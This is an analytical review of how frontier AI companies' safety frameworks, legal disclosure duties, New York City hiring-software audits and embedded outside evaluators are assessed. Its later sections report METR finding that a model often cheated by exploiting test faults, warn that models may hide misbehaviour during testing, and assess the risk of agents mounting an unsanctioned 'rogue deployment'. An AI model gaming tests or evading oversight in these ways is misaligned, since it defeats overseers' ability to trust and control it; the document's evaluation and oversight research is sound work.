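The grading criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), also mostly at SaferAI, adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They want each developer to first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. US aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer would then work out which test results signal that a model might exceed the tolerance, and how well its safeguards must then perform.

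Stelling and colleagues turned this scheme into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Within each group, the graders weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on a criterion. It scores 0 if it never mentions the practice being graded, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, and 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

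One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria) for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This is weaker than having two people score each framework separately, because a reviewer who sees a score of 50 may accept it when they would have chosen 25 themselves. The team doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed, so it gives no figure comparable to the kappas in *Unmitigated?*. But it did publish a reason for every score, with any relevant quotations, so readers can check its judgement.

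### From one score to the total

One criterion is that the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Anthropic's framework creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the policy, including the allocation of resources to it. The graders gave this 75 per cent, noting that the framework doesn't make clear whether the officer takes the risky decisions or independently checks the people who do.

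That criterion is one of six on advising and challenging management. Anthropic scored 10, 50, 25, 75 and 0 on the other five, so its average across the six is 39 per cent. This average counts for a fifth of Anthropic's governance score, which is 49 per cent. Anthropic scored 26, 21 and 41 per cent in the other three groups, and its overall score is the average of all four, 34 per cent.

Anthropic's score for its risk officer therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points to its total. If the graders had given it 50 instead of 75, Anthropic would have lost 0.2 points. It leads OpenAI by one point, so five such changes could reverse their order. Such disagreements are unlikely to close the gap between Anthropic and Cohere, which scored 8 per cent.

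Some of the scores look inconsistent. Amazon received 50 per cent for involving external auditors because it pays outside specialists to try to make its models misbehave. Cohere received only 25 per cent, although it has outsiders run similar tests and also has its security tested independently.

### Low scores, especially for independent oversight

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18), xAI and NVIDIA (both 16), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The median was 18 per cent. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. Measures against losing control of an AI system were also weak, with a median score of 6 per cent.

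The median score for governance was 20 per cent. Most companies explained how they decide whether to release a model, but few described anyone independent who could challenge the decision.

| Governance criterion | Median | Companies scoring 0 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 63% | 0 of 12 | Six companies, 75% |
| External auditors | 10% | 1 of 12 | G42, 90% |
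| Board committee overseeing risk | 0% | 7 of 12 | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 7 of 12 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 8 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 9 of 12 | G42, 90% |

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. They suggest that governance is weak because companies haven't adopted existing methods, while risk analysis is weak partly because the methods don't exist yet.

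G42, an Emirati company that came third, has an unusual advantage because SaferAI helped with the process of writing its framework. SaferAI also helped develop the standard and graded the result, though the graders disclose its work on G42's framework. Without G42, the best score for a management risk committee would be Meta's 25 per cent.

The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic replaced the graded version of its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, although it published long explanations for the change. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that SaferAI updated its ratings that month. For the index, an independent panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The order is nearly the same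 as in the earlier study, but the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the agreement is only modest confirmation.

### Does the grading measure anything except writing?

A grade based on a company's documents can change even when its practices don't. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review decisions about risk. The third version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and the graders lowered the company's governance score, though the councils may well have kept meeting as before.

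A grade can also overstate how well a company manages risk. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Even a company that keeps its promises might choose an incompetent auditor or set a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The graders acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process and can't tell whether the process is any good. Their scale is a little misleading, because it defines a score of 75 per cent partly by whether "implementation appears thorough", which nobody can judge from a framework alone.

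They reply that developers ought to document these practices. Even if Google DeepMind still has its councils, outsiders can no longer find out from the framework which body is responsible, or notice if it stops meeting. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability to the public, but not as a measure of safety.

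Critics can also object to the standards borrowed from other industries. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures because they have decades of data from flights and accidents. A developer that stated a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe would have little basis for the number, yet it would score better than one that admitted it didn't know.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also point out that a company could score 54 per cent by copying its peers, which answers the complaint that scores up to that level are impossible. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

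It is less clear whether the borrowed practices would reduce harm from AI. Still, a risk officer who doesn't answer to the product team seems a sensible precaution in any industry, and I see no reason AI would differ.

But Stelling and colleagues don't compare the scores with any record of incidents, so the study can't show that a company that scored 34 per cent is safer than one that scored 8 per cent.

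Rankings also change when graders look beyond the frameworks. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### What five companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine developers in April 2026 to learn more than their documents show. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered every earlier edition. According to Fortune (2025), five of eight companies had replied to the previous survey.

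One question was how far each company had put its framework into practice.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | The company's own description in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | Implementation in progress |
| Meta | 21% | Substantially implemented |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Fully implemented |
| Z.ai | No framework to grade | No framework published |

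Google DeepMind had the lowest score of the four but reported the most complete implementation. The companies may have applied different standards to themselves, and some had revised their frameworks since the grading. A vague framework is also easier to implement in full than a detailed one. The survey invited companies that chose "substantially implemented" to list what was missing and when they would finish it, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta contain no such list.

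Other answers were more informative, especially the unflattering ones, which a company has little reason to invent. OpenAI reported that external safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. It also had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model card summary didn't mention them.

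OpenAI's answers also show why a simple "yes" can mislead. OpenAI answered yes to the survey's question about testing by organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company. When asked for details, it listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it, and METR had not directly evaluated the model in question, GPT-5.5. Several of the other testers OpenAI named were therefore not independent by the survey's definition, though being paid for a test doesn't mean they softened their findings.

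Answers can also be hard to compare over time. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, Zhipu AI answered yes when asked about outside testing, but explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. A year later, under its new name, it answered no. The company may have stopped outside testing or may never have had any.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Replying to the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company has some incentive to take part. The seven panel members' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the members disagreed. The survey is still useful because it yields specific statements that someone with access to the company could check.

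### What SB 53 and the EU code require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made part of this voluntary reporting mandatory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the first US state law aimed at developers of frontier models. Large frontier developers, which the law defines by revenue, must publish a framework and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. Legislators justified the law partly by finding that not all developers' voluntary reports were "consistent and sufficient", according to the text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases.

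Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so researchers will have only the office's anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers of the riskiest models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories submit their frameworks, and reports on individual models, to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks, so the fullest documents may be available only to regulators.

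SB 53 could make frameworks better evidence of what companies do, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the fine also gives company lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but the graders kept using its older voluntary one because it was more comprehensive.

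By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that some of them lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. This is evidence that the laws encouraged adoption, but it doesn't show whether the companies followed their frameworks.

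By late 2026, there was still little research on compliance itself, and little of it dealt with frontier developers' frameworks. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined documentation on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Of 1,394 documentation pages that mentioned the AI Act, 1,128 (81 per cent) did so mainly through short statements about compliance or who was responsible for it, without explaining how anyone had complied. The study covered only English text and did not check whether the statements were true.

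*OmniCompliance-100K* includes an apparent violation of SB 53 by Mistral, whose documentation for its Mixtral model had few details about safety testing. But Mistral released Mixtral in 2023, about two years before California passed the law, and the rule the dataset cites is the legislators' finding about voluntary reports, which doesn't require developers to do anything.

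## New York City's law requiring published audits of hiring software

Researchers have had longer to study New York City's disclosure law than California's SB 53. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, makes employers publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The law has produced numbers about real decisions, which interviews and annual reports rarely contain. But few employers have published any, and nobody knows how many were required to.

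### What an employer has to publish

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a direct financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

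The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the bank uses software to screen applications for jobs in its New York office, and 100 of the 200 men who apply (50 per cent) and 66 of the 150 women (44 per cent) go forward. The women's impact ratio is 44 ÷ 50, or 0.88. The auditor repeats this for seven racial and ethnic categories and for 14 combinations of sex and race. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

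Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. In an example in the city's rules, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79, but if one more had advanced, it would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group making up less than 2 per cent of the data, but this hides how the software treats the smallest groups.

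### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent). They didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

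The sample came mostly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers added employers from a pilot study that had found 14 employers' audit reports. If all 14 were on the final list of 511 employers, about 11 would be expected in the random sample of 391. Much of the 5 per cent may therefore be employers whose reports the researchers already knew about, and the share among employers in general is probably lower.

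Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report on its website has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that some 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Law360 came close to that conclusion when it reported that the study found "most Big Apple employers have opted out of complying".

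The definition of covered software makes this much worse. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the bank gave the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and a written test 60 per cent, the law would not apply. If it instead gave the test and a reference 30 per cent each, the law would apply, even though the weight of the software's score hadn't changed. The employer chooses the weights and doesn't have to publish them.

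The students found no audit report for 253 of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York. The number breaking the law could be anywhere from none to nearly all of them. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask whether the researchers had missed anything, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York.

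Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. That may be a real and perhaps good effect of the law, but the lack of a published audit doesn't show whether an employer gave up biased software or secretly kept using it.

### Why the published results look so good

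Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. (They also give the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, but nine out of 386 would make it nearly 98.) The published ratios are probably better than those of hiring software in general, although the software may be that fair. Several audit providers told researchers on a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began searching.

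For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41 per cent of full audits would have at least one below 0.8.

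Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 30 people applied to the bank without stating their sex. If all 30 were women and none went forward, the women's selection rate would be 66 out of 180, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. If all 30 went forward, it would rise to 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 per cent could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they spread these applicants across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure was 28 per cent.

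Some audits provide little evidence of how the employer's software behaves. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on such data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results couldn't show whether the software was biased. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product, and readers often can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report.

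Even an audit of the employer's own applicants can test a cutoff the employer doesn't use. If the bank interviews only the top tenth of applicants, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still be much less likely to get an interview.

### What auditors saw inside companies

*Auditing Work*, the companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), helps explain these numbers. Between July and December 2023 they interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of them providers of audits or related services.

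Auditors often struggled to get data. The law puts duties on employers, but the vendor that built the software usually holds the data and may refuse to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. Some clients also had no records of applicants' sex or race. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. Auditors also reported guessing race and sex from names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit.

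Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Readers of the published table could not tell whether an auditor had selected data to produce a good result. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so.

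The interviews also contain some of the few signs that audits affect companies internally. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from insisting they had supplied the wrong data to acceptance. The same auditor said the law had made clients think about responsible AI and write down how their systems worked. This is an auditor's own account of a service auditors sell, and two interviewees said broader consulting paid better than audits, so auditors have reason to present an audit as the start of something larger. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules, so they weren't neutral about the law either. Still, auditors had little to gain by describing how easily someone could manipulate an audit.

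### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors interviewed officials at three city bodies, read policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits had already been reviewed by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

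The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

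The 17 are problems rather than companies, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. They are also only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully. More importantly, the department took the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't.

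The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had mostly waited for complaints, and 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls never reached it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a covered tool without an audit. Few applicants would have known to complain, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved or how much weight it had.

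It is less clear what the department could have done on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. Both may be partly right. The law doesn't stop officials from looking for violations, and city lawyers can go to court to correct them, but the law doesn't explicitly give officials the power to demand an employer's records.

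The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

That may change under new leadership. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, which has more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine. The additional staff would improve the evidence on hiring software mainly if some of them examined employers that have published no audits.

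### Designing a disclosure duty that researchers can use

A register of covered employers would help researchers most, because without one they can't calculate a compliance rate. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, but that would leave out employers that decide they aren't covered. Wright and colleagues would close this gap by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. The city could go further and require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a system, so that failing to declare would be a violation. SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by using revenue to define which frontier developers have the fullest duties.

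A register still depends on honest entries. New York already publishes an annual report on the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, and the March 2026 edition listed a record number. But the city relies on the agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The record number could therefore reflect more tools or fuller reporting.

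A central archive and a common format would be cheaper to introduce. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing audits, partly because employers kept replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 25 reports for 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. With an archive, they could have told whether the other employers had stopped auditing or had moved the file.

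The format matters because 86 per cent of the audits didn't say when the employer first used the tool, and reports often lacked a version number that would show whether the software had changed between audits. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group.

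Neither an archive nor a format would make employers publish results they prefer to hide. Suppose a company's audit shows a ratio of 0.6. The city could fine the company at most about $547,500 for failing to publish for a year. If the company puts the chance of that fine at 1 per cent, the expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500. Publishing, however, might provoke a discrimination case. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle one over software that rejected older applicants. If the company puts the chance of a similar case at 5 per cent, the expected cost of publishing is about $18,000. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a penalty that looks large may not be enough if the city rarely imposes it.

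Legislators could instead protect employers from lawsuits based on what they publish, but that might also protect a company that keeps using discriminatory software. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum permissible ratio, which would make the audits matter more to applicants but also give employers a stronger reason to manipulate them. Having auditors file their results directly with the city would be a partial remedy. Employers could no longer pay for an audit and withhold the results, although they could still look for a lenient auditor.

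Even complete and honest figures would not show the software's effect, because Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to measure human recruiters for comparison. An impact ratio of 0.85 might be better or worse than that of the bank's human recruiters. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers also report results for the alternative to the software.

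## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

The auditors working under New York's law often had to accept whatever data employers and vendors gave them. In 2026, several frontier developers gave outsiders much more access. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for an outside body, has nearly the same access as the company's staff, and can check the company's statements against its internal records. The academics who studied companies from the inside saw only some meetings or documents, and people who grade published safety frameworks see neither.

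How much the public learns depends on the access terms, which set what an evaluator may see and publish and who may remove text. These terms changed several times in 2026, not always in the public's favour.

### An evaluation that needed OpenAI's approval

In June 2026 METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR worked from outside the company, with remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project.

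METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if it was left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was evaluating.

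OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's write-up. METR describes an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Even if METR's account is accurate, it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the findings had been damaging.

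METR also pointed out that future models might behave well in tests only because they had learned to hide misbehaviour. An evaluation just before release can't rule this out, even with better publication rights, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Four companies in one pilot

METR had already tried an arrangement with more access and more editorial freedom. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering the four weeks from 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information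 METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed this approach, with periodic assessments of each developer that METR would combine into a picture of the whole industry. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives some of the reasons. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a test at release can come too late. The risk also depends on the company's procedures and on how staff respond when a model misbehaves. An inspector who tested only the bank's credit-scoring model would not find out whether loan officers review its refusals, or whether anyone would dare to switch the model off.

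METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment in February and March, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. These are judgements about what could happen, and METR based them partly on its own tests and partly on what the companies told it.

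The pilot's terms were less strict than OpenAI's June terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in that the companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR lists several ways the pilot fell short of accountability.

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR saying so. The report covers the four companies that stayed, and readers can't tell whether any others left. Suppose five companies join such a pilot, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of leaving because of something in its private report. The chance that all five stay is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. On these invented figures, about two in three such pilots would lose at least one company, and it would probably be the one the public most needed to hear about.

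The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about these changes only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced what it published. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims that can't be defended is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a regulator or customer would especially like to know which of the four companies manages its agents best. One reader commented below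 METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It also tested companies' controls directly in three-week exercises at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and says it found new vulnerabilities in the systems those companies use to monitor their AI agents.

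### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would have an unusually broad role. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. If evaluators did all of this and could publish the results, they would produce the evidence of use that most research on AI risk management lacks.

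Anthropic began giving METR employees access to its internal AI tools in October. Six employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of these tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasons and approach. METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it can't make public material that would help malicious actors or commercially sensitive material, such as details of its computing power and training.

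Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in the company's offices on its equipment will find it hard to avoid depending on it operationally.

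Outsiders can more easily accept redactions that withhold help from attackers than redactions of commercially sensitive information. Few people would want Anthropic to publish instructions for an attacker, but commercial sensitivity covers much more, including some of the information a reader would need to judge how fast the company's models are improving.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give evaluators less access than employees have. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what it thinks the assessment needs. Mowshowitz thinks this may satisfy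 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, but that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

An evaluator with access to only part of a company's work can still examine that part in depth. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can test saved versions of the model from different points in the run and examine monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. But an evaluator confined to one training run can't detect a worse problem in another.

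Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

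Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. This rule helps protect readers from an employee's mistakes, which are a weakness of studies with one informant per company. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from the most revealing interviews. If an employee says that colleagues routinely skip a safety check, and no record exists either way, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

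Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence. Even so, its job is to help OpenAI fix its models rather than to tell the public how well OpenAI manages them.

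The table compares the main arrangements of 2026.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models; answers about how the company uses and monitors AI | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A finished model, from outside; answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the write-up |
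| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, from inside the company | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers | Request redactions of confidential information; decline to confirm what staff said |

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment to appear after Anthropic announced the new access. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). METR began the work on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The assessment is therefore an early sign of what deep access can produce rather than a clean test of the October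 terms.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study, on which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews, only six more than McGee held alone. Unlike McGee, they also had internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

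METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

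METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. One model he uses makes progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If AI doubled the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55). Doubling the computing power for experiments would supply the remaining factor of 1.37. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would have good reason to buy that extra computing power. Whether to count the purchase as part of AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition.

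METR assessed a trend relevant to risk, not Anthropic's risk management as a whole. Faster progress may bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to build safeguards, so it would be a good reason to examine the company's controls. But an estimate of how fast models improve can't show whether Anthropic follows its safety framework, who has the authority to stop a training run, or whether anyone has used that authority.

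### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

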